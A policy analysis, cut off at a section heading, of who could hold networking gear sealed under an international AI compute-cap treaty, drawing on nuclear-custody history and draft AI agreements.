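# Who should hold AI hardware sealed under an international agreement: national, international or third-country custody

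## What would be stored, and what a custodian has to prevent

Developers train the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models on clusters of thousands of specialised chips, which work on a single model for weeks or months. The chips are expensive and few firms can make them, so most proposals for an international limit on AI development would enforce it through hardware. One possible measure is to remove the networking gear from the largest clusters and store it under seal. This gear includes the switches, network cards, optical transceivers and cables that let the chips work together on one training run. The custodian could be the state that owns the gear, an international body or a third country. A custodian could fail by letting the owner take the gear back in breach of the agreement, or by refusing to return it when it is due.

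The agreement would set a compute cap, a limit on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI model. This is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps of a computation. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and would approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. That ceiling is low. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep together more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025. The halt might last decades, but people could keep using existing AI systems, so the parties would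 have reason to disable large-scale training while leaving the chips running.

### Why a training cluster depends on its network

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI training, such as a data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit). No single accelerator can train a large model in a useful time, so developers give each of many groups of accelerators a copy of the model and a share of the training data. In each step, every group calculates gradients, which are the corrections its data suggest for the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers). The groups then exchange and average their gradients, update the model and start the next step together. The slowest group therefore sets the duration of every step, as *When Scaling Fails* (2026) explains, and one bad link can leave the whole cluster idle.

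Meta's training network gives an idea of how much equipment this takes. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs spread over several buildings. Separate layers of switches connect the GPUs in a rack, the racks in a zone and the zones in a building, and a mesh of links connects the buildings. Compared with a message within a rack, a message between racks takes about 7 times as long, one between zones 15 times and one between buildings 30 times.

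*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) works out how much data has to move to train and run Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Meta trained the model mostly in pods of 128 H100s. At two bytes per gradient, a full set of gradients for its 405 billion parameters comes to about 810 gigabytes. Each pod had to send one set and receive another every 6.2 seconds, which requires 131 gigabytes per second in each direction. Running the finished model (inference) moves only text in and out. A pod that reads 40,000 tokens (word fragments) a second, at 17 bits per token, needs 85 kilobytes per second. In this example, training needs about 1.5 million times the bandwidth of inference.

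Accelerators without networking gear would therefore still be useful. Around ten of them could run one of the best models of 2024, and a pod could train small models on its own. An agreement would have to specify which networking parts to remove. The links inside a rack would probably stay, because Nvidia sells rack-sized machines in which 72 GPUs already form one unit, as Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance*. Some slow outside connection must stay too. Scher and Thiergart considered throttling pods to 1 megabit per second instead of removing equipment, and found that loading the Llama model into a pod at that speed would take about 75 days. They propose allowing a fast connection at intervals, perhaps once every 48 hours. A storage scheme would need something similar, with an inspector watching.

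The missing network makes large training runs harder but does not prevent them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes high-bandwidth interconnection as essential for frontier systems with current techniques. *Covenant-72B* (2026) likewise accepts that state-of-the-art training still largely depends on thousands of tightly connected accelerators, yet it reports training a model of 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that run took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly half of the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose. *Agora* (2026), from Pluralis Research, reports a 40-day run on 330 machines, most of them with consumer GPUs.

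Such methods cut the traffic by sharing gradients less often and compressing them. Scher and Thiergart allowed for a 10,000-fold reduction, which brings the Llama example down to about 13 megabytes per second, within the capacity of a good household line. Sealed storage would therefore hinder a frontier run, far above the cap, more than a run just over it, and inspectors would have to look for substitute links in both cases. Sealed storage would also do little to stop training that uses most of its computing power for inference, for example to generate practice data. Scher and Thiergart already thought a shift to such training possible in 2024.

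### Keeping one necessary part elsewhere

The idea of storing part of the hardware comes from nuclear weapons. A state can keep its warheads in a depot, apart from the missiles that would carry them. Neither is a usable weapon alone, and joining them takes time and involves movements that others may notice. With AI hardware, the accelerators would stay where they are, like the missiles, and the networking gear would go into the depot. This would extend existing proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals for AI agreements into categories. Five of the eight proposals include limits on bandwidth or latency, and one gathers chips into monitored sites, but the categories do not include removing and storing networking gear.

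Once a part goes into storage, "custody" can mean several things, and an agreement has to settle each of them.

Ownership means legal title. Companies hold title to most large clusters, but "owner" below means the state that is responsible for them. Physical possession lies with whoever guards and locks up the hardware. Location determines whose police and army are nearest. Release authority belongs to the person or body that must consent before hardware may leave the store.

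These can be split between different parties. An embassy stands on one state's soil while another state guards it, and Harack and colleagues use that example to show the limits of local control. The host state can still take the site by force, or restrict which people and equipment get in. Release authority can also be joint. In the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose, nothing would normally go in or out unless both parties agreed. However, requiring everyone's agreement gives each party a veto. Harack and colleagues make this point about cryptographic keys, but it applies equally to a warehouse.

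| | Ownership | Physical possession | Location | Release authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National custody | Owner state or its companies | Owner state, under outside seals and inspection | Owner's soil | Shared with an outside body on paper; the owner can break the seals |
| International custody | Owner state or its companies, unless title passes to the body | International body | A host state's soil | International body, under agreed rules |
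| Third-country custody | Owner state or its companies | A state other than the owner and its rival | That state's soil | As the contract or treaty provides; the third state can refuse in practice |

International custody overlaps with national and third-country custody because an international body has no territory of its own and must store the hardware in some country. If the hardware stays in the owner state, the arrangement resembles national custody with different guards. If it is stored elsewhere, the owner depends on the host country as well as the international body.

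### Who might seize the gear

Seizure means taking or keeping the hardware in violation of the agreement, so it includes refusing to hand it over. Those who might seize it have different aims.

- The owner state gains the most. Its accelerators are still at home, and the gear would turn them back into a cluster that can train frontier models.
- A host state gains leverage over the owner, and perhaps favours from the rival in return for delay. It has little direct use for the gear unless it also has a large stock of accelerators. Harack and colleagues argue that a neutral data centre for verification gives its host hardly any power, and that several sites in different countries would weaken a threat to shut one down. Splitting a store would help in the same way, with more sites to guard.
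- A rival gains by denial. It need not carry anything off: if it destroys the gear, or presses the custodian to sit on it, the owner's cluster stays out of action until replacements arrive.
- An armed group could sell the gear or demand a ransom. It could not threaten a city with it, as it might with stolen nuclear material.

### Slow for a cheat, certain for everyone else

Retrieval time runs from a state's decision to take its hardware back until the cluster can train again. If a state decides to break the agreement, every other party wants its retrieval time to be long, because that lengthens its breakout time, which runs from the decision to break the agreement until the state has the forbidden capability. But a state must also be certain of getting its hardware back if the agreement ends, or if it has kept its promises and its rival has cheated. If the rival has cheated, the state needs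 the hardware soon.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long a leading country that has paused would have to respond if a rival secretly advanced. In the main example, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up. Installed computing power keeps growing during the pause, so by month 24 the same advance would take only 5.74 months. The response window is the catch-up time minus the delay before a response takes effect, and cooperation is sustainable while that window is at least 6.89 months. Retrieving the sealed hardware would add to the delay. On these numbers, a retrieval time of more than about five months (12 minus 6.89) would make cooperation unsustainable from the first day of the pause. Gan takes the inputs from a scenario and does not offer them as estimates, so the five-month figure illustrates the trade-off and is not a target for a treaty.

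Storage also delays a state that breaks the agreement, as long as that state needs the stored hardware. If two rivals would each need two months to retrieve their hardware, and inspectors would notice a removal at once, the first to move gains little. A cheating state gains a lead if it has bought or hidden replacement hardware, because then only the compliant state has to wait for the custodian.

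Transporting and reinstalling the hardware takes an honest state as long as a dishonest one. Only the release authority can treat the two states differently, and it would have to decide who cheated while each side accused the other. If release requires the rival's consent, the rival can cheat and then refuse to give it. If the owner's word is enough, an owner that wants to cheat can get its hardware back by claiming that the rival broke the agreement.

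Harack and colleagues regard hardware that a state would lose by leaving an agreement as a credible commitment to stay, and they suggest that states could move more of it to neutral ground gradually and in step with one another. They concede that giving a rival power over one's own hardware looks, at first glance, like a vulnerability. Scher and Thiergart note that a signatory could easily reverse network limits if it left the treaty. They see this as both an advantage and a drawback, since a change of government could undo the limits just as fast.

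### How networking gear differs from uranium

Much of the experience with sealed stores concerns enriched uranium, which has a higher share of the isotope uranium-235 than natural uranium. Unlike networking gear, enriched uranium can be produced on a large scale by only a few countries, stays useful for longer than any treaty is likely to last, and is radioactive and toxic.

Networking gear is an ordinary commercial product. *ACOS* (2026), a paper on optical switches, lists a 64-port switch at $30,000 and a transceiver at $1,100. A standard three-layer network of these switches can connect 65,536 accelerators. It needs 5,120 switches and about 262,000 transceivers for the links between them, which together cost about $440 million. The accelerators themselves would cost more than four times as much at the 2025 H100 price given by Scher and colleagues. A government that wanted to cheat could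 afford a second network, so the parties would have to watch sales of new gear as closely as the stored gear for the agreement to constrain more than the states that meant to comply.

Networking gear also ages quickly. Si and colleagues report that Meta cut the ratio of possible demand to capacity on the links between zones from 7 in its Llama 3 network to 2.8 in its Llama 4 network. If installed computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, gear that served all of a country's accelerators when it went into storage would be enough for only a sixteenth of the country's computing power two years later. The threat of losing the gear therefore weakens each year, and an honest owner gets back something worth less than it gave up. Both problems are smaller with stored uranium.

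Because the hardware is not hazardous, an ordinary guarded warehouse would be enough, which makes storage cheaper and a host easier to find. It also makes theft easier, since thieves need no protection and radiation detectors at borders can't pick up the cargo. Returning the hardware takes more care than returning nuclear fuel. One batch of uranium can replace another of the same specification, but a state that gets switches back from foreign custody must check that nobody has altered them. Harack and colleagues describe a similar worry about hardware that one party tests in private, and propose joint facilities where both sides can inspect at the same time.

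No AI hardware is known to have been held in any of these kinds of custody, so the evidence about custodians is indirect. It comes from plans for nuclear material, draft AI agreements, the record of weapons and nuclear material under seal, experience with computing hardware already placed abroad, and calculation. The nuclear record involves rival states with a great deal at stake, but weapons and nuclear material are very different from AI hardware. The computing hardware abroad is the right kind of hardware, but its owners sent it there to be used rather than sealed.

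## Plans for international custody of nuclear material, 1946 to 1982

In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, American officials drew up the first plan for international custody of uranium and plutonium, the metals from which a state can make a nuclear explosive. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international bank of nuclear material in 1953, and governments adopted the Statute, or founding treaty, of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1956. Experts from many countries finished work on another custody plan in 1982. Any such store has to stand in some country, whose army could seize it. The drafters all faced this problem, and a store of networking gear would share it.

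| Plan | Owner | Place | Release authority | Answer to seizure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American plan, 1946 | An international authority | Many countries, in a strategic balance | The authority, through licences and leases | Other states have similar plants and stocks, and about a year to respond |
| Eisenhower's bank, 1953 | An international agency, by implication | Open | The agency, for peaceful uses | Technical protection against surprise |
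| IAEA Statute, 1956 | The agency for material it acquires; the member state for excess it deposits | Members' own stores or agency depots | The agency, which must return deposits promptly for approved uses | A duty to guard the material and to avoid concentrating it |
| Plutonium storage, 1978–1982 | The depositing state | Mainly countries that separate plutonium | In dispute between three schemes | Inspection, as an extension of existing checks |

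### International ownership, spread among countries

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State asked a committee under Dean Acheson to study the control of atomic energy. The committee sought advice from five consultants under David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power authority. Their work, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

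The Authority would control the world's useful uranium deposits. It would run the mines, the refineries and the plants that enrich uranium or make plutonium, and it would own what they produced. States and companies could do less dangerous work under licence, such as running research reactors, using fuel leased from the Authority. Each lease would give the Authority's staff a right to visit the reactor. The Authority would thus hold title, possession and release authority together.

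Barnard and colleagues preferred international ownership to inspection alone because ownership makes violations easier to recognise. An inspector in a national plutonium plant has to work out what the plant is for. If only the Authority may run such plants, a national one is a violation whatever its purpose. An AI agreement could apply this rule to large training clusters, but could hardly apply it to networking gear, because ordinary data centres everywhere need it.

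*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* did not rely on the Authority to defend its property against a host state. It said a United Nations guard might be desirable but could be "little more than a token". For protection, it relied on the Authority's charter to spread plants and stocks among countries so that none had a decisive share. If one state seized those on its soil, the others would take this as a warning and could use those on their own soil.

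They would also have time. The consultants estimated that the seizing state would need "a year or more" to make enough weapons to influence a war. Making a small number of weapons from the fuel of a licensed power reactor would take longer, perhaps two or three years, because the state would have to shut the reactor down and remove the radioactive waste and the denaturant, an additive meant to make the fuel useless for bombs. These estimates were informed guesses. Oppenheimer had directed the laboratory that built the first bombs, but nobody had ever tried to make weapons from a seized plant.

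The warning time depended on the condition of the material. The consultants wanted the Authority to keep its stocks small and, where possible, denatured, so that no large amount could quickly be made into explosives. Sealed networking gear is a finished product, so a state that seized it would only have to carry it back to the cluster, connect it and test it. The other parties would have much less than a year of warning, unless they stored the gear incomplete, for example with the switches in one country and the optical transceivers in another.

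The idea of a balance between countries is easier to apply to AI hardware, but it has the awkward result that each country can answer a seizure with its own. Suppose two rivals each give up the gear needed to run 100,000 accelerators, and an international body keeps half of each rival's gear in each country. If one rival seizes the store on its soil, it gets enough gear for 100,000 accelerators, half of it foreign but probably usable. The other can do the same the next day, so the first gains only the time the second takes to notice and react. If the whole stock were in one country, that country could seize it and run all its accelerators while its rival ran none.

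The ability to answer one seizure with another would have satisfied the planners of 1946, who wanted to prevent a surprise attack with atomic bombs. It suits an agreement to halt frontier training less well, because once both rivals have emptied their stores, neither has a lead but both are training again. Storing the hardware in countries with few accelerators would avoid that outcome, but the owners could no longer answer one seizure with another and would depend on the hosts to return it.

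### Baruch's penalties and the Soviet reply

Bernard Baruch, a financier and adviser to several presidents, presented the United States' revised plan to the United Nations in June 1946. His opening speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the Authority and the principle of dispersal, which it extended to raw materials. It was less strict about ownership, since the Authority could have either "managerial control or ownership" of the dangerous activities.

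Baruch's main addition was a set of penalties, fixed in advance by the treaty, for violations that included possessing a bomb and seizing the Authority's property. No state could veto these penalties. Without that rule, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could have protected itself, because the United Nations Charter lets each of them block such measures.

Baruch justified this by the shortage of time. A state that seized a plant might have a bomb in 12 months, he said, and much sooner if it had prepared in secret. The consultants' estimate sounds similar, but Barnard and colleagues counted the time to a militarily important number of weapons rather than a single bomb. Baruch added that presumably no nation would start a war with only one.

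Dispersal has a drawback, because every new host state would come closer to having the bomb. Baruch said in the same speech that a country starting from nothing would need several years to make one, and seizing a plant would save it much of that time. Dispersing networking gear has less of this drawback if the host lacks accelerators.

Baruch also thought the public had overestimated denaturing, one of the consultants' safety measures. He was right to be cautious, because 25 years later nobody had shown that denaturing worked in practice. The longer of the consultants' two warning times had depended on it.

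The Soviet Union wanted a different order, with disarmament before control. According to a cable from Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, the core of the counter-proposal by the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, was a ban on producing and using atomic weapons and the destruction of existing ones. Gromyko allowed three months for the destruction. A system of control would follow, and the veto would stay. In July he rejected the American proposals as a whole and in their separate parts.

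The American timetable helps explain the Soviet refusal. Barnard and colleagues made control of raw materials the Authority's first job, which required surveyors with access to every country, including the Soviet Union. The American bombs, plants and stockpiles would pass to the Authority later, on a schedule still to be negotiated. Barnard and colleagues assured Washington that if the plan collapsed partway through, the United States would "at all times be in a favorable position". That advantage gave the Soviet Union a reason to refuse. Critics at the United Nations later complained that the plan postponed everything essential.

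An AI agreement would face the same difficulty if one party had to open its data centres to inspectors long before the other surrendered any hardware. The difficulty would be smaller if both parties deposited hardware in matching stages, as Harack and colleagues suggest. But they would have to agree on what counts as an equal deposit, because the same number of switches would not constrain a large and a small computing fleet equally.

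It is hard to tell how much the details mattered to the outcome, and a better veto clause might have made no difference. Many other delegates privately called the clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *International Faces to the Sun*. But Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* indicate that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or even desirable. The United Nations commission approved a report along American lines in December 1946, with ten votes in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The talks ended in 1949, the year of the first Soviet nuclear test.

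### Eisenhower's bank

By the end of 1953 the United States and the Soviet Union both had nuclear weapons, and neither would hand over its nuclear plants. *Atoms for Peace Speech* (Eisenhower, 1953) proposed only that states producing nuclear material contribute some of it to an international agency, which would use it for farming, medicine and power generation. The agency would also be responsible for "the impounding, storage and protection" of the material (quoted in Milestone Documents, *Dwight D. Eisenhower*).

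Eisenhower said that scientists would devise special storage conditions to make the bank "essentially immune to surprise seizure", but he did not describe them. His promise covered only surprise seizure. Thick walls and awkward containers can delay a raiding party, but not a host government with months to work. The consultants of 1946 had assumed that the host would succeed in seizing the material, and had tried to make seizure worthless. Eisenhower had less reason to worry about the host, because the contributors would keep most of their material and all of their weapons.

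He also did not say where the bank would be located or whether contributors could withdraw their material. The proposed contributions were more like gifts than deposits, because one aim was to draw material away from weapons and a right of return would have defeated that aim.

A bank that takes only a share of the stock would do little to enforce a compute cap. The network that connects 65,536 accelerators has 5,120 switches, but a two-layer network for 2,048 accelerators needs only 96 of the same kind. If those 2,048 accelerators are H100s and each sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40% of its peak, together they perform 10²⁴ operations in two weeks, which is the ceiling Scher and colleagues propose for training runs. A state with the larger network would have to hand over more than 98% of its switches before it had too few for such a run. Voluntary contributions could still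 build trust and give the custodian practice, as long as nobody mistook them for a limit on compute.

### The IAEA's powers to store material

Eisenhower's speech led to the creation of the IAEA, whose Statute contains two sets of provisions on custody. The first covers material that the agency acquires from its members to supply to others. Article IX.H requires the agency to protect this material against weather, unauthorised removal, sabotage and "forcible seizure", and to spread the stock so that no country or region has a large concentration (English text reprinted in East Germany's law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1974).

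The 1946 principle survived in this clause in a weaker form. Barnard and colleagues had wanted the charter itself to include a systematic plan of locations. Article IX.H does not specify what counts as a "large" amount or where material should be stored. It makes the agency responsible for protecting material against forcible seizure but gives it no forces. The agency's reserve of reactor fuel, set up decades later, is stored in a single country, Kazakhstan.

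Article IX also lets a member store the material it makes available on its own premises, which would amount to national custody of an international stock. A member cannot insist that the agency keep its contribution separate from other members'. That rule suits uranium but not switches, because an owner would want its own devices back with the seals intact.

The other set of provisions is closer to sealed storage. Reactors produce plutonium as a by-product, and a chemical plant can separate it from the spent fuel, a step known as reprocessing. Article XII.A.5, in the text printed by Gesetzblatt der DDR, allows a member to use separated material under inspection, for research or in reactors that exist or are under construction. The agency may require the member to deposit any excess with it, but must return the deposit promptly when the member requests it for uses that meet the same conditions.

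Excess is therefore what remains after subtracting what the member needs for research and for the reactors it has named. The Statute does not set the period over which to count those needs. Suppose a member has 1,000 kg of separated plutonium and its reactors use 300 kg a year. If the agency counts one year's needs, the excess is 700 kg. If it counts four years' needs, the member needs 1,200 kg and has no excess. The member also chooses which reactors to name, so a large building programme could reduce the excess too.

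The agency never used this power to call in a member's plutonium, possibly in part because of how the provision is worded. Kupp (1983), in *Purpose and Objectives for International Plutonium Storage*, points to its opening words, "with respect to any Agency Project". The agency's rights cover its own projects and arrangements in which the parties ask it to apply safeguards (accounting, seals and inspections). The drafters had expected the agency to become a major supplier of nuclear material, but most states bought reactors and fuel directly from other states. Later safeguards agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave inspectors the right to verify plutonium, but no general right to take the excess away.

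The agency probably also had a political reason not to use the power. It would have had to tell a member that the member's forecast of its needs was wrong, then find a storage site and a host country for the material. Few members had much separated plutonium in the early years, so nobody had to start that argument. Leaving the meaning of "excess" hardware in an AI agreement to later interpretation would make the same inaction likely. It would be safer to list the hardware to be removed, cluster by cluster, before the agreement took effect.

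### The plutonium storage talks

Interest in international custody revived in the 1970s, when several countries were building or planning large reprocessing plants. Kupp notes that separated plutonium in a bottle or canister is an easy target for diversion or terrorist attack. An article in the IAEA Bulletin argued for a system that would treat all countries alike and regulate the release of plutonium for export and domestic use. It proposed that the states that separated, consumed or supplied the material work out the system together.

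In December 1978 the IAEA's Director General convened a group of experts to design a scheme for international plutonium storage. Most countries with advanced nuclear programmes took part (Turrentine, 1983, *International Plutonium Storage*). The group worked on a single scheme for three years (de Montmollin, 1983, *Proposed Alternatives for International Plutonium Storage*). In early 1982 a group of developing countries proposed a less restrictive scheme, Alternative B, and three other countries responded with one stricter than the original. The experts sent all three schemes to the IAEA's Board of Governors without recommending any.

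Britain supported the idea but wanted a modest scheme. In March 1982 John Moore, an energy minister, told Parliament that the proposals were an extension of existing safeguards, and that he did not expect Britain to store any plutonium except what came from reprocessing in Britain (UK Parliament, *Plutonium storage*). If other countries had taken the same position, the new stores would have been in the countries that already held the plutonium, and the scheme would have changed the rules for releasing it more than its location.

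Suppose the state with 700 kg in storage asks for 400 kg to load a new reactor. Three possible rules, from loose to strict, illustrate the range of choices in the dispute over release. They do not reproduce the wording of the three schemes.

- **Release on the owner's declaration.** The state names the reactor, the quantity and the date, and the custodian hands the plutonium over within days. If construction is three years late, the state has 400 kg in its own store for three years. The IAEA reckons that a first bomb could take about 8 kg, so this is enough for 50.
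- **Release for a verified use.** Inspectors visit the site and check that the reactor will soon need the fuel and that the fuel factory can accept it. An honest state waits some weeks or months. A state with an unfinished reactor gets nothing yet.
- **Release by approval, in batches.** The custodian hands over 50 kg at a time and sends the next batch once the factory has turned the last into fuel. The state never has more than about six bombs' worth of loose plutonium. The custodian may also require consent from the country that supplied the original uranium. If that country objects, an honest state could wait indefinitely.

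A developing country planning its first large reactors had reason to fear the strictest rule, because foreigners would judge whether its energy policy was credible. Under the loosest rule, exported uranium might end up in a bomb, which gave the countries that had supplied it reason to worry. The positions governments took in 1982 are consistent with these concerns, although they may have had others.

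The states involved also did not need an agreement. A state that held separated plutonium could keep it at home under ordinary safeguards and use it without asking a custodian. A strict scheme would have taken some control away from that state, and a loose one would have given other states little beyond what inspectors already provided. Turrentine, who worked for the US arms control agency, thought the remaining task was to find a mechanism "attractive to countries holding separated" plutonium, but nobody found one. *International Regulation of Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (1997) later described a revival of interest, especially in East Asia, with much the same questions still open.

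If a compute cap required its parties to remove their hardware, refusing to settle the release rules would leave them without an agreement, whereas the plutonium holders could carry on as before. Negotiators would therefore have a stronger reason to compromise, but a reluctant state could also block the whole agreement by disputing the details of storage.

### A release request for networking gear

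An owner might ask for 96 switches to replace broken ones in a data centre that runs existing AI models. This use is legal, and 96 is less than 2% of the 5,120 switches in the example, but that is enough for the two-week training run calculated above.

If the owner's declaration is sufficient, the custodian has to release the switches. Under a rule of verified use, an inspector would visit the data centre first, but one visit is not enough. A reactor uses up its fuel and makes what remains too radioactive to handle easily, whereas a switch released for a legal purpose can serve an illegal one the next month, so inspectors would have to keep track of it for as long as it worked. It would be simpler to have the owner hand in a broken switch for each working one, which would keep the total outside the store the same. If the rival must approve each request, it can stall repairs to a data centre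 that the agreement allows.

The hardest request to handle would be a state's demand for all its hardware back because a rival has cheated, and none of the nuclear plans provided for an equivalent. Article XII.A.5 of the IAEA Statute lets a state recover its plutonium only for peaceful uses. Baruch proposed penalties for violations, and the states contributing material under Eisenhower's proposal would have kept their weapons anyway. Only the 1946 plan prepared for a collapse of the agreement, in which case each state would have seized whatever was on its territory. An AI agreement that provided for an orderly return would need new rules, including a time limit for deciding whether the rival has cheated.

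The negotiations are useful evidence about which terms governments reject. In 1946 a great power would not give up its veto over punishment, and in 1982 states with different interests could not agree on release rules. The negotiations provide no evidence about how custody works in practice, because neither plan took effect. No host had the chance to seize the Authority's plants, and no custodian had to decide on a request for 400 kg of plutonium, so the year of warning and the promise of prompt return are untested.

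## What draft AI agreements say about who holds the hardware

Two detailed proposals for AI agreements include rules about who would hold the hardware. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, drafted a full treaty against superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. Their treaty would leave most hardware with its owners, under inspection. Harack and colleagues, led from Oxford, studied how states could verify several kinds of agreement. Their proposal would put some computers in a neutral country. Neither proposal would store networking gear separately, so an agreement that did would have to adapt rules meant for chips or whole data centres.

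### Monitored clusters on the owner's soil

The draft treaty requires monitoring of any group of AI chips above its 16-H100 limit. Chips count as a group if they are in the same place, work together on a task, or have links between machines that carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would have to bring all such groups into sites it has declared to an international technical body. It would also submit a register of the chips, their locations, serial numbers where available and the links between them, and update it at least every 90 days.

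Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay where they are and become monitored facilities, if they can be secured well enough. Owners of clusters with fewer than 1,000 would have to move their chips into larger sites and use them remotely. Governments could offer to buy chips but would not have to own them. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan of 1946, by contrast, would have given an international authority ownership of dangerous nuclear plants and their products.

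On the first day, domestic officials and international personnel would go to the major data centres to stop anyone from smuggling chips out. Verification would then continue on site, for example with inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use. Scher and colleagues do not specify who would guard the sites in later years. The sites are on the owner state's soil and mostly in private hands, so the companies would presumably provide the guards, backed by the state's police. Under this form of national custody, inspectors could report the removal of chips but could not stop a government that ordered it.

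The appendix on finding chips has a slower timetable than the treaty's 120 days. Authorities are expected to have clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents under monitoring on day 1, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Finding those between 16 and 100 would take until the second year. A storage scheme could tolerate that delay, because the clusters with the most networking gear come first. However, inspectors would also need time to remove, count and seal the parts. The timetable doesn't include this work because the clusters would stay connected.

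### Who can approve a transfer

A state that wanted to move AI chips, even within its own borders, would have to give 14 days' notice and get the technical body's approval. The technical body could demand chain-of-custody records, which list everyone who has held the chips along the way, and its inspectors could watch the move. If the chips crossed a border, the sending and receiving states would have to coordinate the route, custody and receipt with the technical body.

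In an emergency, a state could move chips first and report the move as soon as practicable. This makes sense if a data centre is on fire, but in a storage scheme the same exception would let an owner remove its chips on a pretext, and the inspectors would find out afterwards. It would be safer to allow emergency moves only to a second store that the parties had chosen in advance.

Scher and colleagues would count a broken or surplus chip as working until the technical body certified its destruction, and would forbid anyone to salvage or resell its components without permission. This rule would also work well for networking gear. Without it, an owner could exchange broken switches for working ones from storage, then repair the broken ones and build up a second network.

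Above the technical body is an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China. Either can veto any decision of the technical body. Transfers between parties have a presumption of approval, but either country can still veto them. If a store of networking gear followed the same rules, each country could block the release of the other's gear.

The veto would also protect a state accused of cheating. Because the Council acts by consensus, either member could block an inspection of a suspected site on its own territory, or a finding that it had broken the treaty. Bernard Baruch insisted in 1946 that no state should be able to veto penalties. The draft treaty gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, and requires it to open a suspected site within 24 hours once the Council calls for an inspection. But it sets no deadline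 for the Council's own decision, so an owner that wanted its hardware back because its rival had cheated could wait indefinitely for the rival to agree.

### Breakout and the use of force

Scher and colleagues want chips in declared sites so that inspectors can check what the chips are doing or confirm that they are switched off, and so that other states can disable them in an emergency. They also want to limit breakout, by which they mean an attempt to create superintelligence before anyone can stop it. A state has less reason to attempt breakout if it expects others to disable its data centres in time.

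The time available could be very short. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 100,000 H100s running fast 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed could perform 10²⁴ operations, the treaty's ceiling for a training run, in less than three hours. A run a thousand times larger would take about 117 days. If retrieving the chips from sealed storage added a month, the smaller run would take about a month in total, and the larger one would take about a quarter longer. Storage therefore helps most if a fairly small run is already dangerous, but Scher and colleagues stress that nobody knows how large a dangerous run would have to be.

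Scher and colleagues consider the objection that their treaty leaves breakout time too short because the chips still exist. If existing chips and the factories that make them were destroyed, a state might need a decade or more to build what it needed. But people would lose the benefits of current AI, and Scher and colleagues think that inspection and a willingness to enforce the treaty would be enough. Sealed storage would fall between destroying the chips and keeping them in use under inspection.

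Under another intermediate measure in the draft treaty, if inspectors cannot tell what a cluster is doing, its owner must switch it off and let them confirm that it stays off. A government could turn the cluster back on as soon as it had sent the inspectors away. If the networking gear were stored far away, other states would have more time to respond.

Article XII of the draft allows a party to sabotage AI development by cyberattack, seize clusters or attack AI hardware if it has credible evidence that another state is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the treaty. It should first try measures such as sanctions, unless time is short, and it must stop once the threat has ended. It does not need the Council's prior approval, so an accused state could not veto the action, but the Council would review it afterwards.

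Scher and colleagues cite precedents such as the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. But the United States and China, which do most frontier AI development, have nuclear weapons and Iran did not, so a threat to bomb their data centres would be much harder to believe. If the missing part were in a third country, the rival could ask the host to keep it instead of attacking the owner. But if the owner had already bribed or coerced the host, the rival would have to decide whether to strike a country otherwise outside the dispute.

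### What a state loses by leaving

A state could withdraw from the treaty with 12 months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. During that year, it would have to move all its covered clusters and assets such as chipmaking equipment out of its territory and into "Executive Council-approved control", or make them permanently inoperable. After leaving, it could still face force if it tried to build superintelligence.

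The hardware would then need a new custodian in another country, but the draft does not name one. If China withdrew, the United States would be the only original Council member left, and China would hardly accept it as custodian. A third country would be easier to accept. The departing state would apparently keep its Council seat during the year of notice, so it could reject every proposed location. It would then have to destroy the hardware or break the treaty.

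The arrangement gives a state a reason not to announce its withdrawal, because a government that gives notice loses its chips within a year. If it expels the inspectors instead, it still has the chips and can start training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that barriers to withdrawal are hard to make effective, and point out that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty despite the sanctions that followed.

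Scher and colleagues mention three stronger barriers. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's clusters. New chips could be designed to stop working without regular permission from several states. Or the parties could move key AI infrastructure to third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy it if its owner withdrew. The draft treaty includes none of these because Scher and colleagues chose to keep its deterrents to a minimum.

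Their third-country option treats the hardware as a hostage, which the owner forfeits by leaving the agreement. Sealed hardware could also serve as a deposit, which the owner gets back if the agreement ends. The custodian needs to know which rule applies if a state withdraws lawfully because it believes its rival has cheated. It would keep or destroy a hostage but return a deposit, perhaps to a state that invented the accusation. An agreement could combine the two by returning everyone's hardware if the whole agreement ended and withholding it from a state that left on its own, but it would then have to define when the agreement has ended.

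### A data centre on neutral ground

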